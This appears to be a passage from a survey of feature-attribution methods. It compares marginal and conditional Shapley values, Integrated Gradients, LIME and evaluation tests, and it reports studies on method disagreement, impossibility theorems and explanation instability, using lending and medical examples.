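To test their view, Janzing and his co-authors computed both kinds of Shapley value for linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human movement. The marginal values came closer to the correct answer. However, they defined the correct answer as the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is what the marginal function gives for any linear model. The experiment therefore can't show which values are right, only how far the conditional values can be from the marginal ones.

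Sundararajan and Najmi tested the conditional function on a linear model trained on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the features, but the other seven got credit too. They also report that a tiny amount of noise in the data was enough to give every feature equal credit. This happens when no other patient has exactly the same value for any feature. The only person who matches on blood pressure, for example, is then the patient whose prediction is being explained, so blood pressure determines the output by itself, as does every other feature. Counting close values as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be.

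The conditional function can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In one of their examples, the model is 100x + y and three cases of (x, y) are equally common: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For (1, 0), y gets an attribution of about +16. For (1, 1), it gets about −8, although raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output. This happens because people with y = 1 are less likely to have x = 1, and x affects the output far more. An applicant who saw the −8 would wrongly conclude that a higher y had counted against them.

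### The case for realistic inputs

The marginal function has a weakness too, because it combines features of different people. It may give someone with 30 years in their current job an age of 22. No such person appears in the training data, so the model's output for them may mean very little. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard this as the clearest reason to avoid the marginal function.

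They also question whether it matters which feature a model "reads". In the copied-feature example, a model that returns x₂ instead of x₁ would give the same output for everyone who could exist. The marginal values would change from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), while the conditional values would stay at (0.25, 0.25). It does seem odd to explain two models' decisions differently if the models give the same output for all real people.

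Frye and his co-authors tested this on US census data. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the people and was just as accurate. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, but the conditional values hardly differed between the two networks.

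A second experiment used artificial data in which the features that should matter were known. In 99% of 10,000 cases, all 20 features followed a common pattern. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features broke it. A detector learned to spot the outliers perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five highest values. With the marginal function, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while far fewer were wrong with the conditional function.

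The experiment is convincing for this kind of model. An outlier detector flags features that don't fit together, and mixing features from different people creates such combinations. A plain sum like the loan score doesn't have this problem because it treats odd combinations the same as normal ones. Most lending models lie somewhere in between. The researchers could also calculate the conditional distribution exactly because they knew the formulas that had produced the data, while a lender has to estimate it.

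### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two functions should depend on the goal. They recommend the marginal function for understanding a particular model and the conditional function for learning about the world from the data, and they tested both recommendations.

For the first half, they trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then followed each ranking, setting up to ten features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional values gave credit to features that barely affect the model. The test somewhat favours marginal values, since in a linear model they measure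 the effect of setting a feature to its average. It is still relevant to applicants who want a different decision from the same model, as long as they can change one feature without affecting the others.

For the second half, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a group of similar ones and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by their conditional values found more of the 40, because the omitted genes got some credit too. But the marginal function did about as well when the researchers switched to a type of model that spreads weight over similar genes. This approach took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. So even for scientific discovery, the case for the conditional function depends on which model is being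 explained.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit everyone. An applicant who suspects discrimination, for example, wants to know about both the model and the world.

### Problems with either choice

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional functions a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The marginal function relies on the model's output for people who could not exist. To use the conditional function, the explainer must estimate a separate distribution for every set of features, which requires a second model, this one of the data.

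With the conditional function, the explainer must also decide what counts as a feature. The moving company's model recommends only men who lift well. If the background data contain every combination of sex and lifting equally often, each feature gets 0.375. Suppose the data also include the applicant's title, Mr or Ms, which always matches their sex and which the model ignores. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, lifting then gets 0.417, and sex and title get 0.167 each. Sex gets less than half of what it got before, and even sex and title together get less than sex did alone. Two auditors could therefore report different figures for sex in the same model because only one of them included the title. Under the marginal function, the title would get 0 and the other two features would keep 0.375 each.

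Kumar and colleagues raise another objection that applies to both functions. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, all of them get equal credit whatever their values. For example, if the model is x₁ × x₂ and the input is (10, 1), each feature gets 5. They conclude that adding up contributions suits models that are themselves sums, and that Shapley values provide little information about other models. That is too sweeping for the product, where equal credit is defensible because the output would average zero if either feature were missing. But the example does show that the size of a Shapley value needn't reflect how unusual the feature's value is.

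### When a feature stands in for race or sex

Suppose x₁ in the copied-feature example is an applicant's neighbourhood and x₂ is their race, in a town so segregated that one always matches the other. The lender's model reads only the neighbourhood. The lender can truthfully report that race contributed nothing if it uses the marginal function, whereas the conditional function splits the contribution equally between race and neighbourhood. Lenders who practised redlining, avoiding whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there, could have truthfully reported that race contributed nothing.

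Chen and colleagues suggest using the conditional function to find such cases, and it looks like the better tool for that. They trained a linear model to predict deaths among 25,535 people in a US health survey without giving it their body mass index. When they included the index among the features to be explained, it got credit because it correlates with features such as waist size. A sensitive feature that a lender has left out of its model could show up in the same way. They also point out that one can simply check which inputs correlate with the sensitive feature.

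But credit for race under the conditional function doesn't prove discrimination. If average incomes differ by race, race will usually get some credit even in a model that uses only income. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model responds to a feature it never uses. Computing Shapley values also can't settle the legal and moral question of whether a lender may rely on income despite such a difference.

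The conditional function can also fail to expose a model that does read a sensitive feature. Of the moving company's real applicants, 90% are men and 50% are good lifters, all of them men. The marginal function gave sex a credit of 0.05. Under the conditional function, the average output is 0.56 with only the man's sex present and 1 with only his lifting present, because every good lifter is a man. Sex then gets 0.03 and lifting 0.47. Although the company's rule excludes all women, the conditional function, which is supposed to be more revealing, gives sex even less credit than the marginal function does.

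Explanations that use the marginal function are easier to manipulate. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminated against realistic applicants but behaved harmlessly on the unrealistic combinations of features that SHAP creates when it fills in missing values. The explanations therefore made the models look fair. The conditional function prevents this if the estimated distribution is accurate. If the lender estimates the distribution, an auditor has to check that estimate too.

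### Recent attempts to settle the dispute

Newer work has made the disagreement more precise but has not resolved it. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes unifying the two kinds of value by splitting them into parts. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and mainly uses the conditional function. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) calls the choice "not a settled matter" because the two functions lead to different quantities, neither of which is an estimate of the other.

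Gnasso measures importance over a whole population instead of for one person, and provides margins of error for the conditional version. In one simulation, the model is 2x₁ + x₃, and a feature it doesn't use, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional importance is 2.72 for x₁ and 1.28 for x₂, while the true marginal importance is 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With samples of 500 cases, the conditional method detected x₂ in all 60 runs and the marginal method in 5% of runs, about the rate expected by chance. More data wouldn't bring the two methods' estimates together, since each was already close to its own true values.

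The margins of error were less reliable. Intervals that should have contained the true conditional importance 95% of the time did so only 77% of the time for x₁ and 70% for x₂. In another simulation, with a correlation of 0.9, the figures were 73% and 68%, and larger samples didn't help. So the conditional function is hardest to estimate when features are strongly correlated, which is also when the choice between the two functions matters most.

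Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for a group of features when their correlations are about 0.9 or more. In the simulation, x₁ and x₂ together have an importance of 4 under either function, and in the copied-feature example the two features together get 0.5 either way. Grouping avoids the dispute, but it no longer distinguishes between the features. That matters little when two blood tests measure nearly the same thing. But if a lender groups neighbourhood with race, a refused applicant can no longer tell which of the two the model used.

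## Why attribution methods disagree, and whether tests can settle it

Two attribution methods can name different features even when they explain the same output of the same model, with the same reference point and the same values for missing features. Take the model

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂² + 0.2 × x₁

and the case (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference point. The output is 1.2 for the case and 0 for the reference point, so the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both have 1.2 to divide.

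To compute the Shapley value, we change one feature at a time and average each feature's effect over both orders. Changing x₁ raises the output by 0.2 if it comes first (0 to 0.2) and by 1.2 if it comes second (0 to 1.2), so its average is 0.70. Changing x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes second, so its average is 0.50.

Integrated Gradients changes both features together. At the point (α, α) on the path, the gradient is α² + 0.2 for x₁ and 2α² for x₂. Averaging these gradients from α = 0 to α = 1 gives 1/3 + 0.2 = 0.53 for x₁ and 2/3 = 0.67 for x₂.

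So x₁ matters most according to the Shapley value, and x₂ according to Integrated Gradients. Both methods give the 0.2 from the second term to x₁, but they split the 1.0 from the product differently. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because the product stays at zero until both have changed. Integrated Gradients gives x₂ two thirds, because x₂ appears twice in the product. Both rules are reasonable, and nothing in the model or the data favours either one.

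Three other common methods work as follows:

- The plain gradient is the gradient at the case itself, with no path and no reference point.
- Removing one feature at a time, also called occlusion, means setting a single feature to its reference value and recording how much the output falls.
- LIME draws random inputs around the case, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The weights of this sum are the attribution. The explainer decides how far from the case the inputs may lie.

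For the table below, LIME draws its inputs from a normal distribution centred on the case.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.70 | 0.50 | x₁ |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.67 | x₂ |
| Plain gradient | 1.20 | 2.00 | x₂ |
| Removing one feature at a time | 1.20 | 1.00 | x₁ |
| LIME, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.21 | 2.00 | x₂ |
| LIME, standard deviation 1 | 2.20 | 2.00 | x₁ |

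The loan score is a simple sum, so most of these conflicts disappear. With Ann as the reference point, removing one feature at a time gives −8 for income and −4 for years in the job, the same values as the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give. Only the plain gradient would rank years in the job first, because it measures how much one more year or another $10,000 would add to the score, not how much of the gap to Ann each feature accounts for.

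### How often methods conflict in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) began with interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 of the 25 had often seen methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, their order and their signs.

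The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top k features of two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those with the same position and sign. If one method ranks income, debt and age highest, and another ranks income, age and savings highest, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One uses a standard rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

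They applied the measures to data on 4,937 criminal defendants with 7 features each, 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each, news sentences, and photographs. The models included logistic regression, tree-based models and neural networks. The six methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values), plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. The researchers took enough random samples for the explanations to stabilize, so variation between runs of the same method should account for little of what they found.

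With the neural network for defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that their feature rankings were closer to opposite than to identical. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, possibly because their data had more features. For news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, applied to whole regions of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, applied to single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

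Some of the measures are easy to misread. For the defendants, the researchers mostly compared the top 5 of only 7 features. Two random top-5 lists would share 71% of their features on average, and at least 60%, so high feature agreement there is only weak evidence that the methods agree. Rank agreement is more informative because chance would produce only about 14%.

Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed.

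### What practitioners do about it

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same defendant. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers picked the defendant for whom the two explanations correlated best, yet participants said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%.

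A third of the participants' reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tabular data. These reasons mostly concern a method's reputation or the participant's expectations, so they provide little evidence about what the model did with that defendant.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven followed a personal rule, such as using a favourite algorithm or the package with the best documentation. Five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two would measure how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, represents 12 of these 14 people. Fourteen people are too few for a precise estimate, though it would be surprising if most practitioners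 had a sound procedure.

Choosing the explanation that looks right is risky because people tend to prefer what they already expect. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of how a network had recognised animals in photographs. For some animals, their choices correlated strongly with the body parts they considered important, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. If the network had relied on the grass behind the tiger, people might well have passed over an explanation that showed this.

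### Where the disagreement comes from

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that the methods mostly differ in what they measure, and that some being better than others is not the main cause. They sort them into four groups:

1. Methods that measure sensitivity, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad.
2. Methods with a fixed reference point, usually zero, such as gradient times input.
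3. Methods with a reference point that the explainer can choose, such as Integrated Gradients.
4. Methods that approximate Shapley values by averaging over many reference cases.

This explains the pattern in the earlier study. Integrated Gradients with a reference point of zero behaves much like gradient times input, and both have little in common with a plain gradient.

To test the idea, they simulated data in which the outcome was the sum of 12 features' separate effects plus noise, so they knew each feature's true contribution. They trained neural networks on the data and calculated how closely the attributions for 1,000 test cases correlated with the true contributions. After they rescaled the features to average zero, most methods in the last three groups correlated strongly with the truth, although gradient times input did worse when effects were not linear. Plain gradients had a correlation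 of around zero, which turned negative for some categorical features.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different reference points cause most of the disagreement. In data like theirs, changing the reference point shifts a given feature's attributions by the same amount in every case. Such shifts don't affect correlation, so two methods' attributions for each feature can correlate perfectly across all cases even when the methods rank different features highest for the same person.

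Plain gradients did much better in another test, which used 20 features, only half of which affected the outcome. When effects were linear, plain gradients separated the useful features from the useless ones almost perfectly. They are good at identifying which inputs a model uses, even though they are poor at dividing a prediction among those inputs.

Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulations support the conclusion only for models without interactions between features. When a model is a sum of separate effects, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients always agree if they use the same reference point, because both give each feature the difference that its own effect makes. A conflict like the one over x₁ × x₂² could therefore hardly arise in their data. Their study shows that the reference point can cause a lot of disagreement by itself, but it can't show how much methods with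 the same reference point would still disagree when features interact.

Even a single method can give contradictory results. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) explained a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of an image at a time and measured how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the flooded area. They tried five replacements: the darkest value in the data, the average background value, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in random order.

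When patches were replaced with the darkest value, almost everything seemed to support the prediction, and dry land more than water. Water also looks dark on radar, so this replacement may make dry land look like water rather than only remove information. Shuffling the pixels mainly highlighted shorelines. In scenes with wide rivers, using the average background value made water count in favour of the prediction and land against it, while shuffling did the opposite. The scores also depended on the size and shape of the patches. A narrow river got a different score when it was part of a large square than when the patch followed its banks. Someone who saw only one of these maps could not tell which findings came from the network and which from the replacement.

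### Methods as approximations of different kinds

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives a more general account by showing that eight popular methods, including all six in the disagreement study, approximate the model near the case with a simpler one. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood, which is the set of inputs where the approximation should fit, and in the loss function, which measures how badly it fits.

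In the two-feature example, the plain gradient is taken at a single point. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the Shapley value uses the four corners of the square, where each feature has either its reference value or its actual value. LIME fits a weighted sum to a cloud of points around the case. Its top feature changes from x₂ to x₁ as the cloud widens, because the model is curved and a different weighted sum fits best over a wider area.

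The paper also proves that no method can perform optimally across all neighbourhoods, which it calls a no-free-lunch theorem. It recommends choosing a method by how faithful it is to the model. This helps an explainer who already knows which neighbourhood matters, but choosing the neighbourhood is part of the problem. An applicant who might get a small raise needs an approximation that is accurate for incomes slightly above their own, while someone who wants to know why Ann got the loan needs one that stays accurate as far away as Ann's case.

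Much of the conflict disappears if the model is nearly linear in all the relevant neighbourhoods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) therefore proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree, and lets the developer control how much disagreement remains. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both mislead if they share an unsuitable reference point. Training for agreement also changes the model, so it can't help explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

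### Deletion and insertion tests

If methods disagree, one could try to test which of them describes the model best. The most popular candidates are removal tests like those that researchers used to compare reference points. The deletion test replaces the features one after another, starting with the most important, and adds up the model's outputs along the way:

deletion score = f(top feature replaced) + f(top two replaced) + … + f(all replaced)

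A low score is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a high score is good.

As in the comparisons of reference points, the result can depend on the replacement values. The lender refused the applicant with 20 points, so a good ranking should now make the score rise as early as possible. With Ann's values as replacements, replacing income first gives 28 and then 32 points, while replacing years in the job first gives 24 and then 32, so the ranking with income on top does better. With Ben's values, replacing income first gives 22 and then 34, while replacing years first gives 32 and then 34, so the ranking with years on top does better. In each case, the explanation that used the same reference point as the test does better.

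Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, study this problem for linear models and image classifiers. For a linear model, they prove that if the test replaces features with zero, the best ranking orders them by weight times value. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and removing one feature at a time all produce this ranking. If the test instead adds random noise to a feature, the expected change depends only on the weight, and they conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are the best methods. This second proof contains a mistake, because the noise is never negative and so raises the output wherever the weight is positive. By their own formula, the best order would start with the lowest weight. Their broader point that the best ranking depends on the test still holds, since a feature's value strongly affects the ranking in the first test but not in the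 second.

They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs and varying the replacement. Under the deletion test, the ranking of the methods changed a great deal with the replacement. The insertion test gave more stable rankings, but this was because, on average, 80% of its score came from heavily altered images unlike anything the classifier had seen in training. A method can do well on this test by quickly making a very strange image look less strange.

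Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent result. Picard and colleagues tested a wider range of replacements and found that this combined score was also unstable. They attribute these failures to a trade-off in which replacements that remove more information also produce stranger images. Filling the gap with a realistic picture from a generative model doesn't solve this. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, the generative model will replace snow with more snow, and the information the classifier relies on will stay in the image.

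They propose computing, for each classifier, an image that makes the values entering its last layer zero. This image did better than the usual replacements on both of their criteria: it removed information more effectively and stayed closer to normal images. Other researchers could weigh the criteria differently and prefer a different replacement.

Schlegel and Hänsch ran into the same difficulty in flood mapping. When they deleted regions by adding noise, the network labelled the noisy regions as water, whatever had been there. They then replaced water with average land and land with average water. Maps that ranked water above land did better on this test, but no single replacement scheme was the most faithful overall. They also suspect that the shuffling maps sometimes did well by coincidence. Shuffling a small pond mixes water with land and destroys its edge, so the pond gets a high score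 even if the network reacted only to the edge.

### Tests with known answers

Another approach is to build a model whose workings are known and check whether the methods find them. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this with small, hand-built neural networks. Like unit tests in software, each network isolates one kind of behaviour. In the test of conflicting features, for example, one feature can cancel the effect of another, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring in a patient who has just taken fever medicine. The table gives each method's average squared error against the expected attributions, so lower is better.

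| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Interacting features | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME (without regularisation) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

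All five methods got the weighted sum right, but none did best on all the other tests. Gradient-based methods had trouble with conflicts because the cancelling feature pushed the gradients inside the network to zero, so neither feature got any credit. KernelSHAP and the sampling method estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them probably comes more from estimation error than from a difference in the kind of explanation.

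To calculate an error, though, the designers need to know the right attribution, and knowing the model isn't enough. For example, knowing the full formula x₁ × x₂² + 0.2 × x₁ doesn't settle whether the right attribution is (0.70, 0.50) or (0.53, 0.67). Lee and colleagues derived their expected answers by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, which amounts to choosing a reference point and a rule for sharing credit.

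This matters in the test of interacting features, where a yes-or-no feature determines how much weight another feature gets, as when salary counts for more for older applicants. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input matched the expected answer exactly, but the Shapley values didn't. We can't tell from the error figures whether Shapley values handle interactions badly or the test's designers just used a different rule for sharing credit.

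Such tests are more convincing when the competing rules imply the same correct answer. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Any sensible explanation of that response should highlight the trigger word. They measured how much of each method's attribution fell on that word. Removing one feature at a time scored 1.00, sampled Shapley values 0.67 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. They suggest that Integrated Gradients scored so low because it needs inputs halfway between two words, and no such inputs exist.

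Tests with known answers can also catch mistakes. The method DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a test where it should have done almost perfectly. The cause was a discrepancy in a popular software library, and the error fell to zero when the researchers applied the method as its inventors described it. These tests can show that a method is faulty or unsuitable for some type of model, but we can't use them to choose between two sound methods that divide credit among features differently. Lee and colleagues don't claim to provide a definitive ranking.

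### An impossibility theorem

We can ask whether attributions help people with a particular task, rather than which attribution is right. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers the task of working out how a model's output would change if one feature changed a little. For example, the refused applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise their score.

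The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions cover the whole gap in output between the case and the reference point, as they did in the loan example.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution is the same as if its own effect were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the case, that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the type of model is flexible enough to follow lines with many bends. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models don't.

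Suppose that a user looks at the attributions and then decides whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let the sensitivity be the user's chance of being right about a falling model, and the specificity the chance of being right about a rising one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem then states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1. In this sense, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

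The proof uses the fact that the attribution depends on the model's output at the reference data, far from the case, while the user is asking only about what happens near the case. Suppose lender A gives 2 points for every $10,000 of income. Lender B gives 4 points for every $10,000 up to $30,000 and takes away 4 points for every $10,000 above that. Both give 4 points for each year in the job. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and 3 years in the job scores 8 + 12 = 20 with A and 12 − 4 + 12 = 20 with B. Compared with a reference point of zero income and zero years, income contributes +8 and years in the job +12 in both models. But a $5,000 raise would add 1 point with A and subtract 2 points with B. Because the explanations are identical, the applicant could not tell from them which lender had scored the application.

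The general proof does the same for any two kinds of behaviour near the case. It takes a model of each kind and changes its outputs farther from the case, where some of the reference data lie, so that both models have the same attributions. Models that behave identically near the case can also have different attributions. A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain criteria for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results.

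The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all models of a flexible type, but it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. Few lenders would use a score like B's, and an applicant who knows that more income never lowers the score doesn't need an attribution to tell them which way it would move. Bilodeau and colleagues answer part of this objection with a calculation for randomly chosen polynomial models and experiments on eight standard data sets, in which the methods also failed on average.

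The theorem is also compatible with the defence that an attribution answers a contrastive question. For both lenders, income accounts for 8 of the 20 points separating the applicant from someone with no income and no experience, but it is a mistake to read this as advice about what to change.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because it just means that simple explanations can't capture models with many bends. But Lender B needs only one bend to mislead the applicant, so complexity can't be the only reason explanations fail. The paper's own theorems show that, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, attribution to individual features fails, while attribution to groups of features can succeed.

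Assumptions about the model can remove some of the limits that the theorem sets. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative only if the user learns something about the model that they couldn't deduce from the prediction alone. By this standard, common methods are informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust, but not if they can assume little or nothing about it. A lender that wants useful explanations could therefore start by choosing a simpler model, or at least by guaranteeing that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

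The theorem also doesn't cover simpler methods. A plain gradient is reliable for extremely small changes, though not for a raise of $10,000. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model many times on altered inputs. To find out what a raise would do, the lender can enter incomes of $45,000, $50,000 and $60,000 and read the scores. This answers the applicant's question directly and would immediately expose lender B. The number of runs grows quickly when several features change together, since ten features with ten possible values each allow ten billion combinations. The method also requires access to the model, which the applicant usually doesn't have.

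## Different answers from reruns and retraining

Even with the same reference point, rule for missing features and method, running the same software twice can give two different answers. Older work on unstable attributions looked at small changes to the input. In 2019, for example, Ghorbani and co-authors showed that such changes could alter a neural network's attributions. In more recent experiments, attributions vary for the same input because the software draws a new random sample or because someone retrains the model.

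### One model, several runs

SHAP software uses samples to reduce computation. With 10 features, there are 1,024 sets of features to combine with each background case, so using a whole training set of 36,000 people would take almost 37 million runs of the model per applicant. Using 100 background cases takes about 100,000 runs. Even then, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain a model's predictions for 9,000 people.

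One of their examples is a German loan applicant whom a model rated 94% likely to be a bad risk. In one run, the top three features were the loan amount, the number of existing loans and the length of the loan. In another run with the same model and applicant, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

To measure how common this is, they used two random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random draws. One seed controlled the training of the model and the other controlled the choice of background cases. Changing only the second shows how much an explanation varies while the model stays the same. They explained each case five times, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare, and used 100 background cases each time, as the SHAP software's own tutorials often do. The four datasets covered between 392 and 45,960 people, and the models ranged from decision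 trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. They compared the explanations in three main ways:

- **Distance:** the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of attributions.
- **Top-three overlap:** how many of the three highest-ranked features two runs share, in any order.
- **Rank-biased overlap:** how similar the two full rankings are, with more weight on the top places.

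They also counted how often the leading feature changed. For the FT-Transformer, the results were:

| Dataset | Cases explained | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Cases in which the five runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about people who fall seriously behind on payments, the leading feature changed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. But no pair differed enough on the distance measure to count as unstable.

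Both results can be true when the top features are nearly tied. Suppose one run gives income a score of 0.021 and years in the job a score of 0.020, and the next run swaps them. The distance between these explanations is only 0.0014, but the top feature has changed from income to years in the job.

The thresholds also exaggerate the contrast. The researchers counted a distance only if it was larger than expected between two random divisions of a total credit of 0.4. By their formula, that is at least 0.125 for ten features. On this dataset, a run typically differed from the explanation based on all the training data by only 0.006 to 0.010. For the top three, any change in which features were included counted. This criticism doesn't apply to the 42.9%, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

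This result needs a different caution because it covers all 9,000 people. Only about 7% of people in the dataset fell seriously behind, so a lender would probably accept most of them. The main reason could change more or less often among the people a lender refuses. When two features really are tied, neither run misdescribes the model by much, and the harm comes from telling the applicant only which feature ranked first.

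### Stable summaries and confident predictions

A popular alternative to drawing background cases at random is K-means, which sorts the training cases into 100 clusters and uses the centre of each as a background case. Explanations then hardly change from run to run, but they can differ from the explanation based on all the training data. With a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanation in 89% of K-means explanations, compared with 6% of explanations that used randomly drawn cases.

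This can happen because the output for an average person can differ from the average output. Suppose the lender adds 10 points for any income above $60,000. Ann, with $80,000, gets the bonus and Ben, with $50,000, doesn't, so they receive 5 points on average. But a cluster centre halfway between them has an income of $65,000 and gets all 10 points. Every rerun with this centre would overstate the average bonus by the same 5 points. The problem would not arise with a plain sum such as the original loan score.

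Hwang and colleagues don't call the K-means answer an error, because a different background defines a different comparison. A lender could defend comparing an applicant with cluster centres, but it would have to explain why that comparison should matter to the applicant when the centres may not match any real people.

Explanations can also be unstable when the prediction is confident. The researchers compared predictions with probabilities above 90% or below 10% to those between 40% and 60%, and the uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations. But on Give Me Some Credit, several models showed the opposite pattern. This may be because many confident predictions there have small attributions that are close together, so slight sampling errors reorder them. The German applicant's 94% is another example of why a lender can't skip the check just because a refusal was clear-cut.

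### What retraining changes

Retraining a model can change how its features rank even when sampling error is small. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared these two sources of variation on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features (435 pairs). They explained one neural network 20 times with different background samples of 50 cases, and 11% of the pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. With samples of 200 cases, the share fell to 4%. When they trained 20 networks instead, the share was 87%.

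They also prove that no ranking of features can have all of the following properties if retraining can reverse the order of two features:

- **Faithful:** it ranks one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it ranks every pair of features, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the sum of the attributions.)

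The proof takes four steps. Suppose that income matters more than years in the job in model A, and less in model B.

1. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say income.
2. A stable ranking then puts income first for model B too.
3. A ranking that is faithful to model B puts years in the job first.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Starting with years in the job leads to the same contradiction with model A.

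Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, confirmed that the proof is logically sound, but the result rests mostly on the assumption that A and B disagree. An appendix to the paper acknowledges this, calling it trivial that one fixed ranking can't agree with models that conflict. The result's practical importance depends on how often retrained models conflict.

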